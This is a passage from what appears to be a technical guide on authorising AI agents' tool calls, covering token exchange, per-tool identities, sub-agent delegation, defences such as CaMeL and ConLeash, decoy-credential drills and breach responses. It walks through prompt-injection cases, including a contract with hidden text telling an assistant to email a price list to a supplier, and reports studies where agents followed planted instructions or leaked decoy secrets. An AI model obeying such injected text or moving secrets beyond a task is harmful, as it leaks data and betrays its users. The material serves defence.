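Two other drafts, both individual proposals, address gaps in token exchange. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, or what type of entity the actor is. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six ways to preserve and verify the path when several programs exchange a token in turn. Until the IETF settles on an approach, two vendors' products may fill in the "act" field differently, so a company should test them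 together before relying on that field.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, published a white paper on identity for agents in October 2025. The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026 and asked for comments. Both papers describe problems that need solving, but neither contains a specification for developers to build to.

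### One identity per tool, per agent or per task

OWASP's advice on agent identities and single-task tokens leaves open whether each tool needs an identity as well.

The main reason to give each tool its own identity is that a tool may run hostile code. If the whole agent shared one identity, an attacker who took over web search could also reach payments. With separate identities, the attacker gets only what web search can use. Permissions are also convenient to manage by tool, because the company has ten tools, the list changes slowly, and each tool has a clear job from which an administrator can work out what it needs.

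Giving each agent its own identity is better for attribution. If a summary agent and a release agent use the same bug tracker tool, the tool's identity alone is not enough to determine which agent took an action.

Giving each task its own identity offers the tightest limits. A task to summarise one contract could get a token that only allows reading that contract and expires in ten minutes, so an attacker who finds the token an hour later can't use it. This is harder to manage at scale. Two agents that each run 250 tasks a day, with four tools per task, need 2,000 tokens a day. Software can issue that many easily, but something has to decide what each task requires. If the model decides, an attacker who has deceived it can influence the permissions too.

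One token can hold all three kinds of information. It can list Alice as the user, the bug tracker tool as the current actor and the summary agent as an earlier actor, with a scope and expiry to suit the task. But Jones and colleagues say that a service must base its access decisions only on the main fields and the current actor, and that earlier actors are included for information. The bug tracker can log that the summary agent started the request, but it shouldn't use that fact to refuse to close a ticket.

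The authorisation server has to distinguish between the agents when it issues a token. When the tool asks for a token on behalf of the summary agent, the server can issue one with only "tickets:read", and the tracker then enforces that scope. Alternatively, the company can run a separate copy of the tool for each agent. SPIFFE defines a workload as software with a particular configuration and purpose, so the two copies could have different identities. Separate copies are easier to understand, but two agents with ten tools each would need twenty copies.

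For most teams, tool identities are the best place to start, because they are the only one of the three measures that limits a hostile tool's reach by itself. Agent names should follow as soon as two agents share a tool. Task-level tokens are worth adding first for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment, where a ten-minute limit causes little inconvenience and a token left over from yesterday could lead to a large loss.

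## Authorising each call when the agent may be deceived

A payment token that expires in ten minutes doesn't help if someone deceives the agent within those ten minutes. Separate identities keep the tools apart, but the agent still passes what one tool returns to another. An attacker who can put text in front of the agent may thus use several tools without compromising any of them. In the earlier estimate with a 5% yearly chance of a deceived agent, such attacks accounted for most of the risk that remained after giving the tools separate identities.

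### Two valid requests that leak a price list

Suppose Alice asks the agent to summarise a supplier's contract and email the summary to her colleague Ben. The agent needs the documents tool to read the contract and the email tool to send the summary. The supplier has hidden an instruction in the contract, in white text, for any AI assistant to send the customer's internal price list to an address at the supplier. The model treats this as part of the task and proposes two extra calls.

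| Check | Read the price list | Email it to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine, current and meant for this service? | Yes | Yes |
| May Alice do this? | Yes, she works with prices | Yes, she writes to suppliers every day |
| May this tool do this? | Yes, it reads documents | Yes, it sends email |

Either call would be harmless by itself, since Alice may want to see the price list or send the supplier a note. The documents server has no record of where the text will go next, and the email server has no record of where it came from. As with Hardy's compiler, every permission is valid, but one of the requests serves someone else's purpose.

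Stopping this requires a rule that covers both calls, such as "text from the Pricing folder may not leave the company". Only a component that handles both calls can enforce it, usually the orchestrator or a gateway in front of the tools. That component also has to track the text through changes, because the model may translate the price list or compress it into a file before sending it.

Another rule depends on where the recipient's address came from. Alice named Ben, but the supplier's address came from the contract. If the agent may only email people the user named, the leak fails even if nobody has labelled the price list as confidential. The simplest rule is to take away the email tool as soon as the agent reads a stranger's text, but that would stop the agent from doing what Alice asked.

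### Servers that act for any caller

These rules assume that the tool server checks whose request it is, but many servers don't. Suppose the company runs its chat server as a web service on the internal network. An administrator signs in once in the morning, and the server keeps the chat token in memory. At noon a different program on the network sends the server a request to read the management channel. The server uses the stored token, which the chat service accepts as valid, and returns the messages to the program, which didn't have to steal a credential.

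Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. The attacker in their study can send requests to a server that a legitimate user has already authorised, but doesn't control the server or hold any of its secrets. They found servers for Slack and for Amazon cost reporting that signed in once with powerful credentials and then used those credentials for every request. Another server ran Git commands for anyone who could reach it, so an attacker could change Git's settings and make Git run a program of their choice.

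The researchers collected 6,137 public MCP servers written in Python or JavaScript and built a program to examine them in three stages:

1. It finds the place in the code where a tool call begins to run.
2. It follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for an authorisation check on the way.
3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server, makes test calls and records whether they succeed.

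The paper classifies 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) as insecure and 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. If those 737 received no verdict, 52.7% of the servers that did were judged insecure.

| Type of failure | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| Authorises once and caches the result | 242 |
| Checks while running, but incompletely or against shared state | 1,639 |

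These figures add up to more than 2,846, so some servers must have failed in more than one way. The paper's argument centres on cached authorisation, but that is by far the smallest group. Some servers in the largest group also rely on state shared between callers, but missing and partial checks are the more common problem.

Popular projects did no better. Only 23 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Developers had already received reports of two of these, and one project had fixed its flaw by the time of writing.

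Many MCP servers run as local child processes with no network address, and the study doesn't report how many of the failing ones an outsider could reach, so the 46.4% doesn't show what share of servers strangers could take over. A missing check matters much less when only the orchestrator can connect to the server. It matters more once someone puts the same server behind a network proxy, which takes one command.

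In an evaluation based on 100 sampled projects, the detector missed 7.7% of authorisation checks in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript, which could make a safe server look unsafe. It also reported some checks that weren't there, which could make an unsafe server look safe. The researchers ran their live tests locally without real credentials, so they probably couldn't reproduce the signed-in state of every server that needs an outside account.

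### Checking user, agent and tool on every call

A server that authorises once might contain code like this, in simplified form:

```python
if server.token is None:
    server.token = sign_in()
return chat.read(channel, server.token)
```

The safer version checks the caller each time and uses a credential that belongs to that caller's user:

```python
caller = verify(request.token)
if not policy.allows(caller.user, caller.agent, "chat.read", channel):
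    raise Forbidden()
return chat.read(channel, token_for(caller.user))
```

The company should allow a call only if the user, the agent and the tool all have permission for it:

| Request | User | Agent | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's summary agent reads a contract through the documents tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Alice's summary agent deletes a contract through the documents tool | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
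| An intern's summary agent reads the payroll file through the documents tool | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Alice's release agent closes a ticket through the chat tool | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

If the company skipped the user check, an intern could use the agent to read files that only Alice may open. Skipping the agent check would give every agent all of Alice's rights, including the right to delete. Without the tool check, a compromised chat server could close tickets.

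Each call's token can identify the user and the tool in the fields described earlier, and the token's scope can reflect the agent's limits. A local server receives no token, so the orchestrator must check authorisation before passing on the call.

Huang and colleagues propose a weaker version of this remedy. Their server creates a session when a client connects, ties it to a token, a client ID and the connection, and checks later calls against that session. But their sample code accepts any client that gives a saved ID, so a program that learns the ID can impersonate the client. MCP also dropped sessions in July 2026. Sending a signed token with every request avoids both problems.

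Checking all three parties would stop the stranger who asked for the management channel, but it would not stop the price list from leaking, because Alice, her agent and both tools had permission for each call. Preventing that leak requires a narrower grant for the task or a rule about where data may go.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly give parts of a task to other agents, which makes narrow grants more important. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent can do everything the delegator can, from scoped delegation, in which it gets only a subset. In Alice's case, the main agent might ask a sub-agent to read the contract:

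| Who holds the permission | Permissions shrink at each step | Sub-agent inherits everything |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Read, edit, delete and send anything in her account | The same |
| Main agent | Read the Contracts folder and email Ben, until 17:00 | Everything Alice can do |
| Reading sub-agent | Read one contract, until 9:10 | Everything Alice can do |

The sub-agent reads the supplier's hidden line in both cases. If it has inherited all of the main agent's permissions, it can open the price list and email it without involving the main agent. In the shrinking chain it can't do either. It can still return a misleading summary, and the main agent may believe it, but the main agent can email only Ben.

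*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns this into rules that a program can check. A child's permissions must satisfy all of these conditions:

- Its purpose is the same as the parent's or narrower.
- Its data labels, operations and permitted destinations are all subsets of the parent's.
- It may delegate fewer further times than the parent could.

In the paper's example, an orchestrator is allowed to summarise confidential contracts and send the result to the user or to internal systems. It creates a formatting agent that is only allowed to transform text and send it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses at the point of creating the grant, before the formatting agent's model has proposed anything.

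*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that under such rules no agent in the chain can exceed the original grant, because each agent's permissions fit inside its parent's, all the way back to the user's. But the proof assumes that something verifies every step and that every action passes through the check. Muruaga therefore has the infrastructure compute the overlap between the parent's permissions and the sub-agent's role, so that a deceived agent can't choose a larger set. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a test of 5,400 generated chains in which verification took only about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

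Defining a subset of an agent's permissions is harder than it looks. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a system needs an explicit rule to recognise "read customer case 123" as narrower than "read all support records". Numerical limits are also a problem because they can add up. If an agent with a $500 refund limit starts two sub-agents and gives each a $500 limit, neither has a higher limit than its parent, but together they can refund $1,000. The sub-agents' budgets must therefore add up to no more than the parent has left, and the system has to update the total in one step so that two sub-agents can't spend the same money at once.

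The user's identity can also get lost when one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that gives part of a task to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the program the sub-agent runs in. The tool then can't check what the user is allowed to do. Each step has to pass on the user's identity along with the smaller set of permissions.

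### Permission that goes stale during a long task

Suppose Alice starts a review of 400 contracts at nine, and the agent gets a token that lasts until five. At half past ten the company moves her to another department and removes her access to the Contracts folder. If the document store checks only the token, the agent can keep reading contracts for another six and a half hours.

With five-minute tokens, the agent would lose access within five minutes. Renewing them over an eight-hour day takes about 96 requests, which is trivial for software. But the agent would lose access only if the authorisation server looks up Alice's current permissions at each renewal instead of copying the old ones into the new token.

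Delegation makes this harder, because a sub-agent's token may still be valid after the company has cancelled the grant behind it. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the verifier works back from the sub-agent's token to the original grant and checks for revocation at every step. It never reuses the result of an earlier check. The company can therefore stop all the sub-agents by cancelling the main agent's grant, without finding each one's token.

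Checking whether a grant has been revoked requires a connection to the service that records revocations, and an agent working offline may not have one. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that each grant state the longest delay the company will accept before a revocation takes effect. For dangerous actions, it recommends short-lived grants and an online check. A company might accept an hour's delay for reading public documents and none for refunds.

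A permission can also become unsafe before anyone revokes it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. If the reading sub-agent suddenly requests the price list, the system could suspend the main agent's email access while someone investigates, and restore it later without issuing new grants.

Human approvals can also become outdated. If Alice approves a payment of $4,000 to a supplier and the supplier's bank details change before the agent sends it, the agent should ask again. Tying the approval to the exact amount, recipient and account number makes this automatic, because any change produces a call that nobody has approved.

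None of these checks can remove what the agent has already read. If 150 contracts are in its working notes when Alice loses access, it can still quote them. To prevent that, the company has to delete the notes or stop the task.

### Consent by refined options

Most agent products ask the user to approve a tool once or always. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a program that sits between the orchestrator and the tool servers and asks the user to approve a narrower range of actions. It describes each call by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by what the call does to the data.

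In the paper's example, an agent answering a customer wants to search for prices in a project's sales folder. The user can allow access to the current file only or to the whole folder. If the user picks the folder, later searches there run without a permission prompt, but a search of the home directory still triggers one. Users can also set fixed rules in plain language, such as never sending outsiders files that aren't part of the project. When the agent compresses a private file and tries to email the archive, ConLeash still treats the archive as sensitive and blocks the email.

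Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 task records, most of them built to include a violation. A language model wrote the records and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have prompted a question or a refusal.

The researchers then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their count, 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of them, or 95.5%. "Always Allow" caught none, and Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model decides whether a call is safe, caught six.

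The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. They acknowledge that Auto mode instead checks whether an action is dangerous in itself. Deleting a folder in the wrong project looks like an ordinary file operation unless something tracks which project the user meant.

ConLeash is also slower than its advertised 8.2 milliseconds, which covers only the rule check. A language model first has to translate each call into the program's categories, and this took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests. The researchers suggest preparing these translations in advance. Translation errors also caused most of the unnecessary prompts in tasks that used several servers.

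ConLeash's design assumes that tool servers may be faulty but not malicious, and it excludes attacks on the operating system or on ConLeash itself. It has no time-limited rules, so a user can't allow an action for just one day, and permissions can become outdated.

### Attested admission with a closed tool list

A different approach is to decide in advance which servers and tools the agent may use. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system from the software company Enclawed. Each server publishes a small signed document giving its identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be. The orchestrator checks the signature against a list of trusted keys, which nobody can change while the system is running. It also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses any other tool the server offers.

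The orchestrator repeats the server check before each call, so a server can't pass once and keep its access indefinitely. In the strict version, a failed check blocks the server. In the open version, the orchestrator only gets a warning and may continue.

Metere had a language model invent ways around the checks. The system refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that weren't on the list and all 14,378 forged documents. These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because the system accepts only exact name matches and the model had no key to sign a forgery. The hand-written tests were more informative because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a genuine document from the wrong host. Enclawed, which sells the product, ran the tests.

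If the closed list allowed the agent both to read documents and to send email, it would not have prevented the price list from leaking. The company could replace the email-sending tool with one that only creates drafts, so that a person has to press "send". That would stop the leak by removing the agent's permission to send email, even if the deception went undetected.

Metere leaves three threats out of scope: an approved server that misbehaves within its permitted tools, harmful content in permitted calls, and hostile users who share one gateway. The system also doesn't detect when a server keeps a tool's name but changes what the tool does. It can reject an expired signing key but has no online way to revoke a compromised one.

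### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads documents and web pages but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter can check those tags against the company's policies and block the call.

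For Alice's task, the program would read the contract, have the second model summarise it, and email the result to Ben. The hidden line never reaches the first model, so it cannot cause that model to add a step that reads the price list. The line could still distort the summary.

This protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three CaMeL agents the task of summarising job applications from a database and sending the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the main agent both treated this text as data. But the main agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email as well.

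Multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the data separately. The main agent can write "send the attached summary to Julie", but the interpreter rejects the request if any text from a tool appears in the instruction itself.

The October 2026 tests used five models and 949 attack cases per model for each setting. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model, with 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark.

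They also ran the tests with data policies switched off, so the results measure whether an attacker could add steps to the plan. A policy would be needed to stop an attacker who only changes a value within the plan, such as the account number on an invoice the user asked the agent to pay. Untrusted text can also influence which of several planned steps the program takes, and the interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values.

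CaMeL treats the user's request and the output of some tools as trusted. It doesn't control what a hostile tool server does inside its own process, so it still needs the isolation described earlier. Its policies also apply to only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check a whole plan, before it starts, against rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network".

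| Design | What it checks | Main reported result | Threats it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConLeash | Whether the call stays within what the user approved | Caught 278 of 291 excessive calls in real sessions | Malicious tool servers; attacks on the operating system or ConLeash |
| Attested admission | The server's signed identity and the tool's name | Refused 27,025 unlisted names and 14,378 forgeries | Misuse of permitted tools; harmful content; hostile users sharing a gateway |
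| CaMeL | The plan and, with policies, the origin of each value | Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and to zero with multi-CaMeL | A malicious user request; hostile code inside a tool; altered data if no policy covers it |

The results don't show which design works best, because each team tested its own system against a different problem. The company could combine the designs by giving every agent a closed tool list, adding ConLeash on employees' laptops, and reserving CaMeL for agents that read strangers' text and can send money or data out.

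### People approve prompts without reading them

Asking the user to approve a call is a weak defence if the user always says yes. Before their study of ConLeash, Li and colleagues asked the 16 participants how they dealt with approval prompts. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. The sample was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and people may not describe their own habits accurately. But the answers are believable because most prompts appear when nothing is wrong.

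ConLeash is designed to ask users less often and to limit the harm from a careless approval. In the user study, it approved 41.9% of tool calls because an earlier decision covered them. Participants chose a limited form of "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited form in the ordinary interface. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

This shows people liked the narrower options, but not that they read them. Someone who clicks without reading can pick the broadest option or approve the next warning too. Users would still see many warnings, since ConLeash flagged an average of 5.6 excessive calls per session in the 50 real sessions. The paper doesn't report how many unnecessary prompts ConLeash would have added.

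Rules that users can't override with a click are more dependable. Participants wrote 48 such rules in plain language, and ConLeash enforced 45. The failures came from vague wording such as "don't touch my photos". In the larger test, however, ConLeash blocked only 86.4% of the records that broke a fixed rule when the task used a single server, and 73.9% when it used several. Some rules needed distinctions the program couldn't make, such as which email addresses belong to outsiders.

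The company should therefore require human approval only for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. The approval prompt should show the recipient and amount from the call itself, not the agent's description, because a deceived agent will make the call sound reasonable.

### Strict rules block useful work

The evidence for this objection is stronger. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) found a worse trade-off. CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.5% to 2.5%, but agents using it completed only 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, a less restrictive defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages are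 all multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 cases, and 2.5% would then be a single successful attack.

Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planner set the plan before seeing any data. If Alice asks the agent to "do whatever the contract requires", a planner that can't read the contract can't know which tools it will need. An ordinary agent would read the contract and continue, but it would also continue after reading an attacker's instructions.

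CaMeL lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by 13.4 points, or about one task in seven, even for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models tested and so likely the best at writing plans. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more. These results also depend on good documentation, because the planner needs to know in advance what each tool's output looks like. The researchers added this information to every tool description before the tests, and a company that skipped this step would probably see a larger drop.

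The company can also choose where to accept the loss. Processing invoices follows nearly the same steps every time, so a fixed plan should rarely get in the way, and a mistake could cost a lot of money. Researching a new market is hard to plan in advance, so the company could let the agent read freely but give it no way to send anything except a report to the person who asked.

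## Testing the separation and revoking access

All of these protections depend on settings that someone may have got wrong. The company can check them by planting fake secrets in a test copy of the system, treating one tool as hostile and recording what that tool can take. The results also show which secrets to replace if an attacker takes over the real tool.

### Planting decoys and running the drill

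A decoy secret, also called a canary token or honeytoken, looks like a real credential but has no legitimate use. The company needs twelve different decoys, one in place of each real secret, so that a decoy found in the wrong place can be traced to a single tool. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) puts each decoy exactly where the real credential would be and ends it with six random letters and digits. The paper states that an agent can't tell these decoys from real values by their form, but each one begins with "CANARY", so a drill that involves a model should use decoys in the format of real keys instead.

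Each decoy should also open a test account that contains only dummy data, because the drill has to show which services accept the decoy. If a service doesn't offer test accounts, the company can build a stand-in for the service, but that won't test how the real service checks tokens.

1. **Copy the system.** Keep the same containers, user accounts, folders and network rules, but leave out every real secret.
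2. **Replace one tool's program with a probe.** The probe runs with exactly the access the tool had.
3. **Search everywhere.** The probe should try every route the company traced for the inventory grid, and open any vault whose token it finds. It should also look for tokens in network traffic, which Shen and colleagues list as another place to steal them.
4. **Try the credentials.** Present everything the probe found to every outside service and to the other nine tool servers. At the right service, also attempt something the tool may not do, such as deleting a repository.
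5. **Compare the result with the inventory grid.** Then restore the tool and repeat with the next one.

The probe shouldn't contain a list of the decoys, or it will find them in its own memory. It can output everything it reads and leave the matching to a separate program. Running the probe once in the original shared arrangement also checks the probe itself, because it should find all twelve decoys there. If it finds only nine, a later run that finds none is weak evidence that the separation works.

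A tool passes if it meets all five of these marks:

- The probe reads the decoys that the grid marks "needs" for that tool, and no others. For a tool behind a credential broker, it should find no secrets for outside services.
- Each credential works only at its own service and only for permitted operations.
- The probe can't connect to the metadata service or to any address outside the tool's list.
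- Every attempt to use a credential appears in the logs within five minutes, under the right tool's name.
- Within five minutes of the company revoking the tool's access, none of its credentials work.

The five-minute limits are a choice, and a company could reasonably set a shorter one for payments.

### A result with one failure

Suppose the company has put each tool in its own container with only its own secrets. The first two marks come out like this:

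| Tool treated as hostile | Decoys it needs | Decoys found | Services that accepted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1 | 1 | Search | Pass |
| Bug tracker | 1 | 1 | Tracker | Pass |
| Chat | 1 | 1 | Chat | Pass |
| Email | 1 | 1 | Email | Pass |
| Calendar | 1 | 2 | Calendar, email | **Fail** |
| Documents | 1 | 1 | Document store | Pass |
| Code | 2 | 2 | Code host, package registry | Pass |
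| Customer database | 1 | 1 | Database | Pass |
| File storage | 1 | 1 | Storage | Pass |
| Payments | 2 | 2 | Payment provider | Pass |

The calendar probe found the mailbox token in /srv/office/mail/token.json because the calendar container mounts all of /srv/office. The email container mounts only /srv/office/mail, so the email tool could not read the calendar tool's login. The fix is to mount /srv/office/calendar in the calendar container instead, correct the grid and run the calendar drill again.

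The company got 119 of the 120 tool-secret pairs right (99.2%), but the one it got wrong was the mailbox token, which could let an attacker reset the password for the payment provider. The pass mark is therefore zero extra decoys rather than a percentage.

If the grid marks a secret as "can reach" but the probe doesn't find it, the company should keep the entry until someone identifies the change that closed the route.

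### Leaving decoys in the live system

Decoys can also serve as alarms in production. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes one such alarm in *Grafana security update* (2025). On 26 April 2025, an intruder triggered one of the thousands of decoys in the company's code and infrastructure. The security team traced the intrusion to a recently enabled GitHub workflow that had exposed a limited number of tokens. Grafana Labs later confirmed that the intruder had not changed any code or reached production systems.

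A decoy credential is still useful after a theft, because a thief who tries to use it triggers an alert. But *PHANTOM* (2026) warns that common generators produce decoys that don't resemble an organisation's real credentials, and that attackers can tune scanners to spot them. The company should therefore base its decoys on its own naming conventions, and shouldn't treat the absence of alerts as proof that nothing has been stolen.

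### What each log entry must contain

If all ten tools use one account, a log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T03:12:40Z",
  "account": "agent-service",
  "action": "documents.read",
  "resource": "Pricing/list.xlsx",
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

Any of the ten tools could have made this request, for any agent and any user. With a tool identity, the entry can be much more useful:

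```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T03:12:40Z",
  "user": "alice@acme.example",
  "agent": "summary-agent",
  "task": "task-4821",
  "tool": "spiffe://acme.example/tools/documents",
  "credential_id": "tok-7f3a",
  "source_address": "10.0.6.14",
  "action": "documents.read",
  "resource": "Pricing/list.xlsx",
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

An investigator can now look up task 4821, see what Alice asked for and check whether it had anything to do with prices. The credential ID lets them find everything else done with the same token. The entry must never include the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could then steal it.

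Outside services rarely record all of these fields. A chat service's log may show which token was used but not which agent used it, so the company has to record the rest at its gateway or authorisation server and match the entries by credential ID. It should keep the logs where no tool can edit them.

Even a complete log entry shows only the identity the caller presented. If a thief uses the documents server's token from another computer, the entry shows that server's name, and the source address may be the only sign of the theft. If text in a supplier's contract misled the agent, the user field still contains Alice's name.

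### The order of work after a compromise

1. **Stop the tool.** Disconnect its container from the network, pause it and save a copy for investigators.
2. **Revoke its identity.** Make the authorisation server, the identity service and any broker refuse it, and cancel its refresh tokens.
3. **Replace every secret within its actual reach.** Cancel all the old secrets before issuing any new ones, and use the drill's results to decide which secrets to include.
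4. **Review what the attacker did.** Start from the earliest possible time of compromise, not from the discovery, and look for new keys, accounts and mail-forwarding rules as well as stolen data.

An attack on Aqua Security, which maintains the Trivy scanner, shows how much the third step matters. Attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's build system in late February 2026, and the team replaced its credentials on 1 March. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the replacement was incomplete, and the attackers published the poisoned release on 19 March using credentials that still worked. On 22 March, after Aqua had contained that attack, they returned and published two more malicious versions.

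Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, a record of the vulnerability, reports that the team revoked the old credentials over a few days rather than all at once. During that time, the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets. Nobody has shown that they did, but revoking every old credential before issuing new ones would have made it impossible.

The drawback is that tools stop working between the cancellation and the replacement. In the company's original arrangement, all ten tools would go offline. With separate secrets, this affects only the compromised tool, which the company has already stopped.

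In May 2026, Grafana had an experience similar to Aqua's. Malicious code ran on its build machines on 11 May and leaked credentials. Grafana replaced them but missed one. An attacker began copying its repositories with that credential on 14 May and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. teiss, a security news site, reports that Grafana had initially believed one of the compromised workflows was unaffected. A company that replaces only the credentials an attacker probably reached can therefore leave a stolen one working.

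The second response was much broader. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company suspended every GitHub application within about three and a half hours of confirming the attack, and took about 30 hours to deal with the last credential that might have leaked. It finished reviewing repositories for data loss 18 days after the confirmation. The company also made each repository switch to a broker that issues short-lived, narrow tokens before normal work could resume.

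### Twelve replacements or one

| Arrangement | Secrets to replace after one tool is compromised |
|---|---|
| All tools share everything | 12, plus the orchestrator's own |
| Separate secrets, code or payments server | 2 |
| Separate secrets, any other tool | 1 |
| Calendar server before its repair | 2 |
| Web search, calendar and bug tracker under one identity | 3 |
| Tool behind a broker | 0, but revoke the tool's identity |

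If each replacement takes 20 minutes, twelve take four hours and one or two take 20 to 40 minutes. These counts assume that the attacker didn't use one secret to reach others, which only the review can establish. The company should count from the drill because, in the case of the calendar row, someone working from the container's list of variables would replace the calendar token but leave the attacker with access to the mailbox.

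### Refresh tokens that outlive the tool

Deleting a tool deletes its stored tokens but doesn't necessarily cancel them, as with remote servers that users remove from Claude Code. Suppose an attacker has copied the calendar server's refresh token, which lasts 90 days. The authorisation server still lists the token as valid, so it will keep issuing access tokens to the attacker for up to 90 days after the company deletes the calendar server.

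Replacing refresh tokens at each use doesn't solve this, and deleting the tool can make the theft harder to notice. If the tool and the thief both use the same refresh token, the authorisation server can detect the second attempt and cancel access for both. Once the tool is deleted, only the thief uses the token, so there is no reuse to detect.

The company therefore has to cancel the refresh token at the service that issued it, either with OAuth's standard revocation request or on the service's settings page. An access token issued earlier may still work until it expires, because some services check only its signature and expiry time. In the drill, the company can test the cancellation by saving a copy of the refresh token, removing the tool using its normal procedure and then trying the copy, and the test passes only if the service refuses it.

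### The METR key theft

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an API key stolen in March 2026 and took about three weeks to deal with the theft. METR (2026) published its own account on 31 August. A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, through an app largely written by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login, which exposed it to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its model provider's key, added an SSH key to keep access to the machine, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* that this figure is the credits' commercial value and not a direct loss, because the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

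METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages from large evaluations. Its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had exceeded the rate limit. METR also wasn't paying for the usage, so cost didn't limit it.

A spending limit would have contained the theft, but METR says it was impossible to set one on that kind of key at the time. The attacker used an average of about $29,000 a day. At that pace, a limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped them after about four hours each day and held the total to about $105,000, even if nobody had checked. That limit might also have blocked METR's own evaluations, so METR would have needed a separate key for small experiments.

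**Expiry** would have helped less. If the key had lasted one day, a thief with only a copy of it would have used about $29,000 of credits. But this attacker could also log in to the machine, so they could have collected each new key if it arrived there automatically.

An alert on total usage could easily have been missed among the evaluations, but one on a key for a single researcher's experiment would have stood out because that key's normal usage would have been small. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, reduced false alarms and made its credentials expire sooner.

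An alert that somebody reads the next morning comes too late to stop some thefts. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes attackers who steal access to models and resell it. In some incidents, charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, according to the report's findings quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a case in which attackers made over 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or more than 17 a second. Another attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts while watching the victim's billing page. Limits on individual keys would probably not stop this, so the company also needs a cap on the whole account. Google's advice includes spending caps, quotas for each model and keys that work only with certain models.

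### What a passed drill leaves untested

The probe shows what hostile code can take, but not what data a working agent may carry from one tool to another. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 147 tasks that used eight harmless MCP servers, with decoy secrets in the files, databases and web pages but no attacker. Some tasks, such as writing a summary or a script, could be done without copying the secrets. In those tasks, GPT-5.2 still copied secrets somewhere they didn't belong in 11.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 41.3%.

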